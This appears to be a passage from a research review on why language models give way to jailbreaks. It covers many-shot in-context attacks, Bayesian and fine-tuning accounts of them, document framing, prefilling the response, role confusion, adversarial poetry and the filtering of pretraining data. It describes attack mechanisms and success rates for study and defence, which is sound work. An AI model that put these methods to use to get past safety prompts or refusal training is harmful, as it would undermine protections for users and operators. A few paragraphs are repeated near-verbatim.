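Suppose a base model has λ = 0.5 and Δ = 1, and the operator's prompt contains three refusals. The log-odds are −3, so the weight on P_H is about 5%. Three harmful examples from a user bring it back to 50%, and six raise it to 95%. With ten refusals in the prompt, the user would need thirteen harmful examples to reach 95%. Each refusal the operator adds therefore requires only one more harmful example from the user.

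The formula is a sum, so order does not affect it, and a refusal at the top of the prompt counts as much as one just before the final request. That is probably wrong for real models. When Chen and colleagues moved a single safe example to different places in an attack on a safety-trained Llama model, the success rate changed greatly. The formula also counts each copy of an example as new evidence, but when Kim and colleagues repeated one harmful example, the safety-trained Gemini 1.5 Pro complied less often.

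Both problems come from the second assumption, not from Bayes' rule. If P_H and P_S can depend on earlier text, the formula with P_H(prompt) and P_S(prompt) still holds, but it no longer reduces to a simple sum. For example, a reader who thinks the writer of a transcript might change partway through would reasonably give the latest responses more weight. The inference account can therefore allow for order, but it then no longer predicts that a fixed number of safe examples offsets each harmful one.

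### An earlier theorem about long prompts

Wolf and colleagues derived a similar result before Wei and colleagues, using sentences in place of examples. They score each sentence from −1 to +1 on a behavior such as politeness, and assume that the harmful distribution's average score never exceeds some negative level γ. A parameter β is the minimum evidence that a sentence from the harmful distribution provides on average. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

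(1/β)(ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Wolf and colleagues conclude that a long enough prompt can elicit any behavior that the model has some probability of producing, however small. Training that makes the behavior rarer increases the length required, but a finite prompt can still elicit it.

They also prove results for three defenses. A safety prompt at the start increases the sufficient length roughly in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best of n responses adds only (ln n)/β sentences to that length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals enter the context and count as evidence for the safe distribution, so the attacker needs more text in total than with a single prompt. The runs of offensive replies in the Gopher dialogues may be the reverse of this effect.

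To estimate the parameters, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models to express either good or bad versions of an attitude, such as agreeableness or opposition to immigration. These models stood in for the two distributions, which nobody can extract from a real model. The estimates of ln(1/λ) ranged from 18 to 30, so λ was at most about one in 66 million. With estimates of β between 5 and 20 and ε = 0.05, the formula still gives a length of only about one to seven sentences.

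In an experiment on the safety-trained Llama 2 13B chat model, responses began to change after about three sentences written by a badly behaved version of the model, which had been fine-tuned to express one attitude. A default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of full demonstrations before it often gave harmful answers. This difference may arise because sentences from a model fine-tuned in this way are unusually strong evidence, and because an attitude is easier to change than a refusal to help with a crime.

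#### Base and safety-trained versions

Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base version of Llama 2 13B. The base model produced some bad responses after a single sentence, when the chat model's responses were all still good. Its other responses were mostly irrelevant rather than well behaved. Its estimated β was 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's.

This suggests that safety training may have two opposing effects. It makes harmful behavior rarer, which lowers λ, but it may also separate harmful behavior more sharply from safe behavior, which raises β and makes each harmful sentence shift the log-odds more. In an invented example, a model with ln(1/λ) = 3 and β = 1 and a model with ln(1/λ) = 15 and β = 5 would both need three harmful sentences to bring the log-odds close to zero. The second model would be no harder to attack, even though it would be much safer when not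 under attack.

Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture. Some of the difference in β could come from how the sentences were separated in the two tests. The chat model's test used markers for the user's turn, which have a special meaning for that model, while the base model's test used ordinary punctuation and line breaks.

### Why later examples may count for less

If every example had the same strength, the log-odds would rise in a straight line as examples accumulated. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the rise slowed instead: GPT-4's success rates on AdvBench, converted to log-odds, rose by 4.4 between five and ten demonstrations, 1.5 between ten and fifteen, and 0.1 between fifteen and twenty. This is only a rough check, because a success rate across many requests is not the model's weight on P_H, and the model may refuse some requests however many examples the prompt contains.

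Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds when the evidence per sentence shrinks, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If the nth sentence provides evidence in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1, the total grows without limit, in proportion to n^(1−η). If the total equals the square root of the number of examples and λ = 0.01, reaching a weight of 95% on P_H would take 57 examples instead of 8. Diminishing evidence could therefore explain why some models stay safe after a dozen harmful examples but not after a hundred. If the evidence shrank so fast that its total stayed finite, a model with a small enough λ could stay safe under a prompt of any length.

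Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this kind to real data. In their formula, the log-odds start at a prior value and rise with N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a fitted constant. They tested the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two forms of nihilism, giving it up to 128 examples of answers that matched the trait. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities.

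The probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, and leveled off. This S-shape comes from converting log-odds to probabilities. Raising the log-odds from −5 to −3 increases the probability from 0.7% to 4.7%, while raising them from −1 to 1 increases it from 27% to 73%. As with the power law, a smooth underlying change can therefore look like a sudden jump.

Yes-or-no questions are a convenient test because the answer is a single word whose probability researchers can measure directly. The same formula is less certain to fit a model writing a long harmful answer.

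### A scaling law with a prior

Arora and colleagues turned the inference account into a formula for the average probability of the next example after n examples of the same kind:

p(n) = [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn)]

The parameters have the following meanings:

- ρ₊ is the prior weight on the distribution that matches the examples, such as harmful behavior, and ρ₋ is the weight on the alternatives.
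- P₊ is the probability of an example under the matching distribution, and P₋ is its probability under the alternatives.
- K is the efficiency of learning, which allows one example to count as more or less than one full update.

The log of the ratio of the two terms in the denominator gives the log-odds of the matching distribution, ln(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn·ln(P₊/P₋), so K·ln(P₊/P₋) corresponds to Δ in the mixture model. As n grows, p(n) approaches P₊, the ceiling of the curve.

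For example, let P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.1 and K = 0.1. The two distributions have equal weight after about 22 examples if the prior is 0.01, and after about 33 if it is 0.001. Training that reduced only the prior, from 0.01 to 0.001, would move the curve to the right by about 11 examples and leave its ceiling at 0.8.

#### Llama 3.1 8B before and after training

Arora and colleagues fitted the law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They used three personality tests, two reasoning tests, and harmful requests from HarmBench paired with compliant answers. For HarmBench, they measured the probability of a fixed, compliant opening phrase rather than judging whole answers.

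Instruction tuning reduced the weight the model gave to harmful behavior before seeing any examples (the prior), on both HarmBench and the personality tests. But as the number of examples increased, the weight after seeing them (the posterior) approached 1 with or without tuning. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning changed the prior but not how well the model could learn harmful behavior from examples.

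The appendix gives a less tidy picture. These are the fitted values of the ceiling and the efficiency:

| Test | Parameter | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Ceiling P₊ | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| HarmBench | Efficiency K | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Personality tests | Ceiling P₊ | 0.98–1.00 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Personality tests | Efficiency K | 0.026–0.067 | 0.109–0.160 |

If training had changed only the prior, the two columns would match. On HarmBench, the instruction-tuned model's ceiling is less than half the base model's, so even with a posterior of 1 it would use the compliant opening only 39% of the time. It may resist harmful examples better than the conclusion suggests, or it may start its harmful answers with other words. On the personality tests, the instruction-tuned model has the higher ceiling and follows the examples more consistently. K alone does not determine which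 model learns faster, because the speed also depends on P₋.

The posterior's rise toward 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula makes this happen eventually whenever P₊ is greater than P₋, whatever the prior, and Arora and colleagues built that condition into their fitting method. The data can show how soon the posterior approaches 1, but the law cannot describe a model whose posterior levels off below 1. The base model's higher prior on harmful behavior is more informative, and it agrees with the other evidence that base models need fewer harmful examples.

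### Objections to the inference account

The Bayesian law's good fit does not show that a model is weighing evidence, because formulas without that interpretation fit about as well. Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, a version of the power law with upper and lower limits, and a logistic curve. On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the average error was 16.3% of the mean probability for the Bayesian law and between 16.0% and 16.8% for the other three. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

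The Bayesian law extrapolated better, at least on small models that the researchers trained on artificial data. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's average error was 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law and 8.1% for the logistic curve. The advantage largely disappeared when they fitted the formulas to 20% of the curve.

All four formulas were least accurate on HarmBench, which tests the behavior that matters most for jailbreaks. The Bayesian law's error there was 19% of the mean for Llama 3.1 8B but 121% for Gemma 2B, which makes the prediction useless for Gemma 2B.

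#### Training can change more than the prior

Arora and colleagues also used the small models to test directly whether fine-tuning changes only the prior. They first trained the models on text from five simple random processes, then fine-tuned them to favor one. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly moved the prior toward the favored process. With more fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting the other four.

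Direct preference optimization had broader effects. It reduced the probabilities that the models assigned to examples from all five processes, including the favored one, and changed the shape of the learning curves so that none of the formulas fit them well. Dai and Patel's results on OLMo also suggest that this stage of training matters, since harmless examples stopped raising harmful compliance after it. Enough training of the right kind might therefore change how a model learns from harmful examples. However, the small models are very different from commercial ones, and they lost general accuracy, which no developer would want to give up.

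#### Sensitivity to order

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) raises a more basic objection. If the order of a set of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions must not depend on it. They must also satisfy the martingale property, which means the learner cannot change its average prediction by inventing more data. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and makes up results for 49 more. Its average prediction for the 100th patient should be the same as before, because it has received no new information.

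Falck and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, using three artificial tasks with known answers. The property held in short generated sequences. In longer ones, some of the models' predictions drifted, and their uncertainty did not fall with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

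The result counts against the log-odds sum, which ignores order. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that a model uses examples to infer what kind of text it is continuing, because the tasks involved simple random data, whereas the order of exchanges in a real conversation carries information. Arora and colleagues claim only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave.

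### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaking without any reference to inference. They start from ordinary fine-tuning on N harmful examples, which changes a model's weights from Θ₀ to

Θ_harm = Θ₀ − a·Σ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

L measures how badly the model predicts the harmful answer yᵢ to the request xᵢ. ∇L is the direction in weight space that would make this prediction worse, so moving the weights the opposite way makes the harmful answer more likely. The constant a is the step size.

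When the same examples are in the prompt, the weights stay at Θ₀. But as the model processes the text, its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Earlier theoretical work showed that the effect of this on the next layer is the same as if that layer's weights had changed slightly after each token. Chen and colleagues argue that these apparent changes point in the same direction as fine-tuning on the examples. If they are small, they shift the model's internal activity Z for the final request x by approximately

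ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z(x)·∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)

where η is an effective step size. The shift lasts only as long as the examples are in the context.

Researchers gave two safety-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token and plotted it in two dimensions, chosen so that ordinary harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups. After one example, the request was among the harmful prompts, which the models refuse. It moved toward the harmless prompts with each increase in the number of examples, and after 16 it was clearly among them.

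The drift does not establish that the examples act as fine-tuning. The formula for ΔZ divides by N, so it gives the average effect of the examples, which would stay about the same if more examples of the same kind were added. The formula can explain why the attack grows stronger with more examples only if η increases with N, and the derivation does not show that it does. The formula also holds only for small changes, but the measured drift moved the request from one group to the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is approximate and omits some details of real models.

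The drift also does not lead directly to compliance. Qwen answered only 22% of harmful requests after 32 examples, although the plotted request had already moved to the harmless side after 16. Either that request was easier to shift than most, or a model can still refuse when its internal activity looks harmless in two dimensions. Longer context may also explain some of the movement, since the experiment varied only the number of harmful examples.

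### What would tell the two accounts apart

The drift in activations does not show which account is right, because the inference account is also compatible with it. Bigelow and colleagues also changed their model's behavior through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. They obtained the vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. Steering moved the whole learning curve left or right, as a change in the prior would, and its effect on the log-odds added to that of the examples. If moving the activations in one direction is equivalent to changing the odds, examples that change the odds could well produce a visible drift.

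The order of the examples is a better test of particular versions of the two accounts than of the accounts in general. The log-odds sum and the formula for ΔZ, which averages over the examples, both ignore order. But each account also has versions in which order matters. In the fine-tuning account, the latest examples could have more influence if the model makes one update after another. In the inference account, they would have more influence if the model allowed for a change of writer.

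A more promising approach would use the difference in how the two accounts define an example's strength. In the inference account, strength depends on how much more probable the response is under P_H than under P_S. In the fine-tuning account, it depends on how badly the model predicts the response and how relevant the resulting update is to the final request. Researchers could write harmful answers in an unusual style, or fill them with obscure facts, to make them harder to predict but no more indicative of a harmful writer. A stronger attack would then favor the fine-tuning account, while no change would favor the inference account.

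Researchers could also compare prompting with real fine-tuning. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on sixteen harmful examples, put the same examples in another copy's prompt, and measure whether the internal activity of both copies moves in the same direction on a range of new requests. If the fine-tuning account is right, the two should match closely, even on harmless requests. Repeating the comparison on a base model and its safety-trained version would show whether the drift depends on refusal training, which the derivation by Chen and colleagues does not require.

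A novel can quote an encyclopedia entry, so once a chapter heading has appeared, a page of encyclopedia prose is weak evidence that the text is not a novel. Similarly, if the prompt looks like a larger document that quotes an assistant's transcript, refusals are about as likely in that document as in a real transcript, so they would have almost no effect on the odds. With the three refusals discounted in this way, even the weakest cue in the table would raise the weight to 91%, and additional refusals would not help.

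But a title or web address inside a user's message may be a weaker cue than it looks, because people paste articles, stories and forum posts into conversations with assistants. Such a cue should have little effect as long as the text still looks like a user's message. Operators therefore have a reason to mark clearly where the user's text begins and ends, although a base model reads these marks as ordinary text that a user can imitate.

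## Presenting the prompt as a document in which harmful text is expected

In document framing, the attacker changes the apparent source, title, layout or style of the prompt until it looks like part of a document in which harmful text is normal. Unlike an in-context attack, this requires no examples of bad behavior for the model to copy. Base models respond to such cues, but no published experiment appears to have tested the cues against a fixed safety prompt. The best measurements come from safety-trained models, some of which resist unusual framing well while others hardly resist it at all.

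### How a base model recognizes a kind of document

A base model learns to predict text from every kind of document in its training data. To do this well, it has to use whatever the text reveals about its origin, such as a web address, a title, the layout of headings and speakers' names, or the formality of the language. Suppose the question "How long do tortoises live?" appears in three places:

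| Document | Cues before the question | Likely continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | A title, short factual paragraphs, numbered references | A range of years for several species, with a reference |
| Forum thread | A username, a date, informal spelling | A story about someone's own tortoise, or a question about the species |
| Novel | A chapter heading, a child visiting her grandfather | The grandfather's reply, which may be a joke or a change of subject |

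The question and the model's weights are the same in all three cases. In the novel, a good prediction may not answer the question. A safety prompt works the same way, by making the text look like a transcript in which a polite assistant answers next.

Such transcripts are one of many kinds of document. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 subjects and 24 formats such as academic writing, tutorials, documentation and question-and-answer forums. Subject and format were nearly independent, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 means complete overlap. The subject of a request is therefore weak evidence of the kind of document it belongs to. A passage about poison could come from a safety leaflet, a news report or a crime novel, and each would continue differently.

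Text in an assistant's style may be more common in the training data of newer base models. One of the quality filters that Wettig and colleagues tested selects web pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The selected pages would contain a larger share of text in this style than the unfiltered web does.

People who work with base models already use document cues to get better output. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang et al., 2024), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, includes eight kinds of writing from both chat models and models that only continue text. For paper abstracts, the researchers instructed chat models to write an abstract for a given title, but gave continuation models a line that announced the abstract's full text and named the website it came from. After reading ten outputs per model for each kind of writing, they concluded that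 continuation models "benefit greatly" from a prompt that names the source website. This was an informal judgment of quality, and the continuation models included a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

### Why one cue can outweigh several examples

The mixture model, which treats a language model as a weighted combination of sources of text, also applies when the sources are kinds of document. By Bayes' rule, each feature of the prompt shifts the odds by how much more common it is in one kind of document than in the other. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a forum or an encyclopedia, and each chatty sentence is twice as common in forums. Five chatty sentences favor the forum by 32 to 1. If the text also has a reference style that is 1,000 times as common in encyclopedias, the odds favor the encyclopedia by about 31 to 1. That one cue counts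 as much as about ten chatty sentences, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

The same calculation applies to a safety prompt. If each refusal has strength Δ, a cue that is R times as common in harmful documents cancels ln(R)/Δ refusals. In the earlier example, a base model with equal starting weights, Δ = 1 and three refusals in its prompt had about 5% of its weight on the harmful distribution. The table shows this weight after adding one cue.

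| How much more common the cue is in harmful documents | Refusals it cancels | Weight on the harmful distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 33% |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 83% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 98% |

These ratios are invented, and nobody has measured real ones for a prompted base model. The table also assumes that refusals remain equally strong evidence after the frame changes, which may not be true. A novel can quote an encyclopedia entry, so a page of encyclopedia prose is weak evidence against a novel once a chapter heading has appeared. Similarly, if the prompt looks like a larger document that quotes an assistant's transcript, refusals are about as likely in that document as in a real transcript, so they would have almost no effect on the odds. If the three refusals had no effect, even the weakest cue in the table would raise the weight to 91%, and adding more refusals would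 not lower it.

A title or web address inside a user's message may be a weaker cue than it looks, because people paste articles, stories and forum posts into conversations with assistants. Such a cue should have little effect as long as the text still looks like a user's message, so operators have a reason to mark clearly where the user's text begins and ends.

### Models as simulators

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes prompted base models as playing characters. The preamble sets the scene, as in the script of a play, and the sample exchanges show how the assistant talks. The most plausible continuation is what that character would say next. This description is necessarily short, and the conversation that follows extends or overwrites it. A user can therefore lead the model to play a very different character, drawn from the many in the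 novels, screenplays and interviews in its training data.

Shanahan and colleagues point out that the comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor prepares one part in advance. A language model produces a range of possible characters that fit the text so far, and the range narrows as the text continues. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object has not picked one. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. By the same reasoning, a safety prompt makes careful assistants likely but leaves some probability for characters who have behaved well so far but will not continue to.

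An earlier essay, *Simulators* (janus, 2022), distinguishes the model (the simulator) from the characters and events in the text (the simulacra). The simulator is like a law of physics, which can govern people with opposite goals as well as objects with no goals, such as rocks. A model that only predicts text can therefore simulate agents with any aims, within the limits of its ability. These agents are short-lived, and others can replace them when the scene in the text changes. If this is right, an attacker can remove the assistant from the text by changing the scene, without having to persuade it.

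The simulator view is hard to refute by experiment because almost any output fits some character. Shanahan and colleagues offer it as a vocabulary for describing behavior and deliberately take no position on whether characters exist as distinct structures inside the model. The likelihood calculation is easier to test because it implies that cues rarer in assistant transcripts should have more effect.

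The view also describes an ideal predictor better than it describes real models. When Kim and colleagues added meaningless pseudo-Latin to a jailbreak instruction that rarely worked alone, the safety-trained Llama-3.1-70B accepted 95% of harmful requests. That result is hard to explain as a sensible inference about the document. Safety training probably makes the view less accurate, because it rewards a model for something other than predicting text.

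*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* raises another objection, that models also change the text they learn to predict. If a chatbot explains a formula well, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model learns it from them. The same process affects safety prompts. Web text from before ChatGPT contained few conversations with AI assistants, while later text contains many, including refusals and probably published jailbreaks. A newer base model may therefore predict more accurately how a careful assistant behaves and how it can fail.

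### Toxic continuations of web text

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often base models continue web text with toxic text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 at each of four levels of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. Each model continued each first half 25 times, by up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored the prompts and continuations for rude or disrespectful language. The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

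| Base model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90 | 60 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 88 | 48 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 87 | 50 |
| CTRL, with its code for web text | 85 | 50 |
| CTRL, with its code for Wikipedia | 82 | 44 |

These rates are high partly because each prompt had 25 chances to produce toxic text. If every prompt of a given type had the same risk, GPT-2's figures would mean that about 8% of single continuations were toxic after toxic prompts and 3% after non-toxic ones. The true averages are higher if the risk varies between prompts. GPT-3 is more than a thousand times as large as the GPT-2 model in the table, yet the two had almost the same rates, so size alone did not reduce toxicity.

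*GLaM* (2021), a later paper on another large base model, used the same dataset and found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. The paper links this to a common observation that prompts sometimes influence large language models too strongly.

Some non-toxic prompts suggest that the models may be inferring something about the document, not just repeating the tone of the words in front of them. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five models to produce highly toxic text at least once. Many of these were toxic themselves, but some of the innocuous ones contained an opening quotation mark or the beginning of a set phrase. A quotation mark adds no harmful words, but it shows that someone is about to speak, and quoted speech can be much ruder than the prose around it. This observation comes from reading the prompts, and the researchers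 did not report removing the quotation marks to see whether the toxicity fell.

A model trained on data that includes abusive text can learn which sources and styles tend to go with abuse. The classifier rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded pages from some offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of that dataset, the figure was 2.1%. At least 212,000 documents in the replica, or about 3%, came from links shared in communities that Reddit banned or restricted. Less reliable news sites had a higher share of toxic pages.

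Toxicity is only a rough guide to the harm that a safety prompt should prevent. Rudeness is different from useful help with a crime, which a polite text can give. Perspective API also overestimates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or uses African American English.

### Experiments with source labels

Researchers can test a source cue separately with CTRL because its developers trained it with codes that mark each text's source. According to their list of models, Gehman and colleagues tested the same model with a Wikipedia code and a web code, although at one point they describe the Wikipedia version as trained only on Wikipedia. When given only a code, the model produced significantly less toxic output with the Wikipedia code than with the web code.

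The difference nearly disappeared when half a sentence of real text followed the code. These prompts averaged twelve tokens. Changing the code from web to Wikipedia lowered the log-odds of at least one toxic continuation by about 0.2, while changing from toxic to non-toxic prompts lowered them by about 1.7, several times as much.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test on base models with 1.6 billion parameters. They trained one model in the standard way and another with each document's web address placed before it for only the first 90% of training. They then had both models generate text with no context and after Wikipedia's address. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models' output, but more for the model trained with addresses.

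A web address also affected how well this model answered questions. Without examples in the prompt, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after a trivia site's address, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. For the standard model, addresses invented to suit each test raised average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Web addresses may therefore be weak cues for ordinary base models, which are not trained with one attached to every document. Gao and colleagues measured toxicity only with a respectable source, so their results don't show how much a disreputable one would increase it.

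None of these experiments includes a safety prompt. A proper test would give a base model the same safety prompt and the same harmful requests each time, and change only the kind of document the text appears to be. It would also need a harmless frame of the same length, since added text can affect how often the model refuses, whatever its content. Repeating the test with more example refusals in the safety prompt would show whether they still have an effect after the frame changes.

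Without such a test, the size of the effect on a prompted base model is unknown. The CTRL results suggest that a bare source label would have little effect against a safety prompt of a thousand tokens. A longer passage in a matching style might have much more, because each sentence would add evidence about what kind of document it is.

### Filtering and labeling harmful pretraining text

If base models learn about harmful kinds of document from their training data, developers could remove or label those documents. Gehman and colleagues compared early versions of both approaches by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. The table again shows the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

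| Further training of GPT-2 | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 48 |
| Non-toxic documents only | 59 | 23 |
| Documents labeled toxic or non-toxic, with the non-toxic label in the prompt | 84 | 44 |
| Toxic documents only | 96 | 77 |

Training on selected documents helped much more than labels did. More than half of the toxic prompts still led to toxic text, perhaps because GPT-2 retained some of what it learned from its original data.

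Filtering before pretraining avoids this problem but requires a classifier that can accurately distinguish pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages that are themselves harmful. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents one that labels web pages as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. On the paper's test set, 88% of the pages the classifier marked as toxic were toxic. It caught 81% of the toxic pages, so nearly a fifth of them would stay in the training data.

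Some developers filter for much less than this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sensitive personal information and content that is "not safe for work". They leave the targeted detection of individual harms to future training runs.

Filtering pretraining data more strictly might not make a model harder to attack. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing text related to biological threats from pretraining data kept dangerous knowledge out of a model, and the protection held up against later tampering. But filtering does not seem to protect similarly against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which models pretrained on filtered data were sometimes less robust to certain attacks in the prompt than models pretrained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. This may be because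 a model can't easily reconstruct specialist knowledge it has never seen, but can learn from entirely harmless text to comply with requests.

A model may also need some exposure to harmful text to recognize it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that models are worse at identifying toxic text when they see less of it in pretraining. Its own experiments used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering out individual tokens made the models easier to control on medical questions, while filtering out whole documents did not. This advantage may not carry over to toxicity, because abusive text consists largely of words that also appear in harmless documents. With medicine, the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

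Maini and colleagues scored pretraining documents for safety and, instead of only deleting harmful ones, rewrote them to explain the potential harm while preserving useful historical and scientific information. This changes the kinds of text in which a dangerous subject appears, so a model becomes more likely to continue a prompt on that subject with a warning. They measured a fall in harmful completions, but it came from several changes to the data together, and they did not test whether it would persist if the prompt were framed as a different kind of document.

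Labeling harmful text in the pretraining data would mark it as harmful without removing it. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Korbak and colleagues, who put a quality score from a separate model in front of each pretraining document. Starting a prompt with a high score then leads the trained model to produce text that people prefer. An operator could use such a label as a strong cue in a safety prompt, but would have to stop users from adding their own labels.

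Labeling can also weaken a model's ability to infer the hidden properties of a text from a short context, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in tests on artificial languages. A base model trained on labeled text might miss some of an attacker's unlabeled cues, but it might also learn less from a short safety prompt.

### Requests in verse

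Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusal training makes a model respond to what a request asks for, regardless of how it is written. They had a language model rewrite 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark as poems, then sent the prose and verse versions to 25 safety-trained models from nine companies. Three of these models also judged the responses, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two of them rated it so. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

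| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 |

Verse raised DeepSeek's rate by 62 points but Anthropic's by only 3, and the rate fell slightly on one small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Safety training can therefore make a model largely insensitive to this change of style, but most of the companies had not achieved this by late 2025.

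The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand. These succeeded 62% of the time on average, ranging from 0% on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, larger models gave unsafe responses more often, possibly because they understood the metaphors better. OpenAI's two open-weights models and xAI's two models showed the reverse pattern. With only 20 poems, a five-point difference is a single response.

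Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably a lower bound because they judged responses conservatively. But they acknowledge that language-model judges tend to overcount unsafe responses, and they count a response as unsafe even if it merely engages with a harmful request in a compliant way. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than either rate because the same judges rated both.

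It is less clear that verse works by document framing, since readers don't expect harmful instructions in poems. A simpler explanation is that refusal training used mostly prose, so the models learned to refuse requests that look like the ones in training. The study did not separate the effects of rhythm, figurative language and narrative. A safety prompt with three examples covers far fewer styles than refusal training, so a prompted base model might be even more sensitive to style, but nobody has tested this.

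Developers can also train against the effect. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, added a training objective that encourages a model to behave consistently when the same request appears in different forms. Across tests of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the objective improved consistency by 33.5% on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

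### Fiction and text-completion interfaces

Role-play is closer to document framing, because it places a request in a fictional setting where the usual rules may not seem to apply. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open-weights, safety-trained models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. Role-play was among the three most effective types, along with prompt injection and an automated search for adversarial text. Role-play still works against recent safety-trained models, but the ranking does not show how much of its effect comes from the fictional setting.

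The same study found a larger effect when the attacker could control the start of the model's response. In an ordinary chat interface, the developer's software adds markers that separate the user's message from the response. A text-completion interface accepts one continuous string, so the user can write both the message and the start of the response. The user then decides what the document looks like, much as they would with a base model, even though the model is safety-trained.

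Li and colleagues compared the same type of persuasive text in two positions. It raised attack success rates by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's message, and by 34.6 to 41.4 points when placed at the beginning of the response. Controlling the response's opening multiplied the success rate by 3.4 on average. The largest increase was on Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, from 0.6% to 96.5%.

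The type of text was the same, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. The models evidently treated the text as their own answer when it came after the response marker. This effect is only partly due to document framing, since an answer that has begun to comply is also easier to continue than to retract. The base model Olmo-3-7B was similarly sensitive to trivial changes in the opening of its response.

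Role markers are an imperfect barrier even in a chat interface. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the internal activity of trained models and found that writing style affects a model's representation of who is speaking more than the markers do. A base model has no training on such markers. An operator who runs a base model behind a safety prompt can keep control of the response's opening only by removing from the user's message any text that imitates the prompt's headings.

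## Harmful text as behavior to continue or as evidence to consult

Evidence framing presents text in a prompt as material to consult rather than behavior to continue. For example, harmful text may appear as a search result, a quoted article or the output of another program. As described earlier, eight examples of reckless advice made the safety-trained Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview give bad answers on unrelated subjects. Evidence framing explains why this effect almost disappeared when Liu and colleagues presented the same advice as document snippets.

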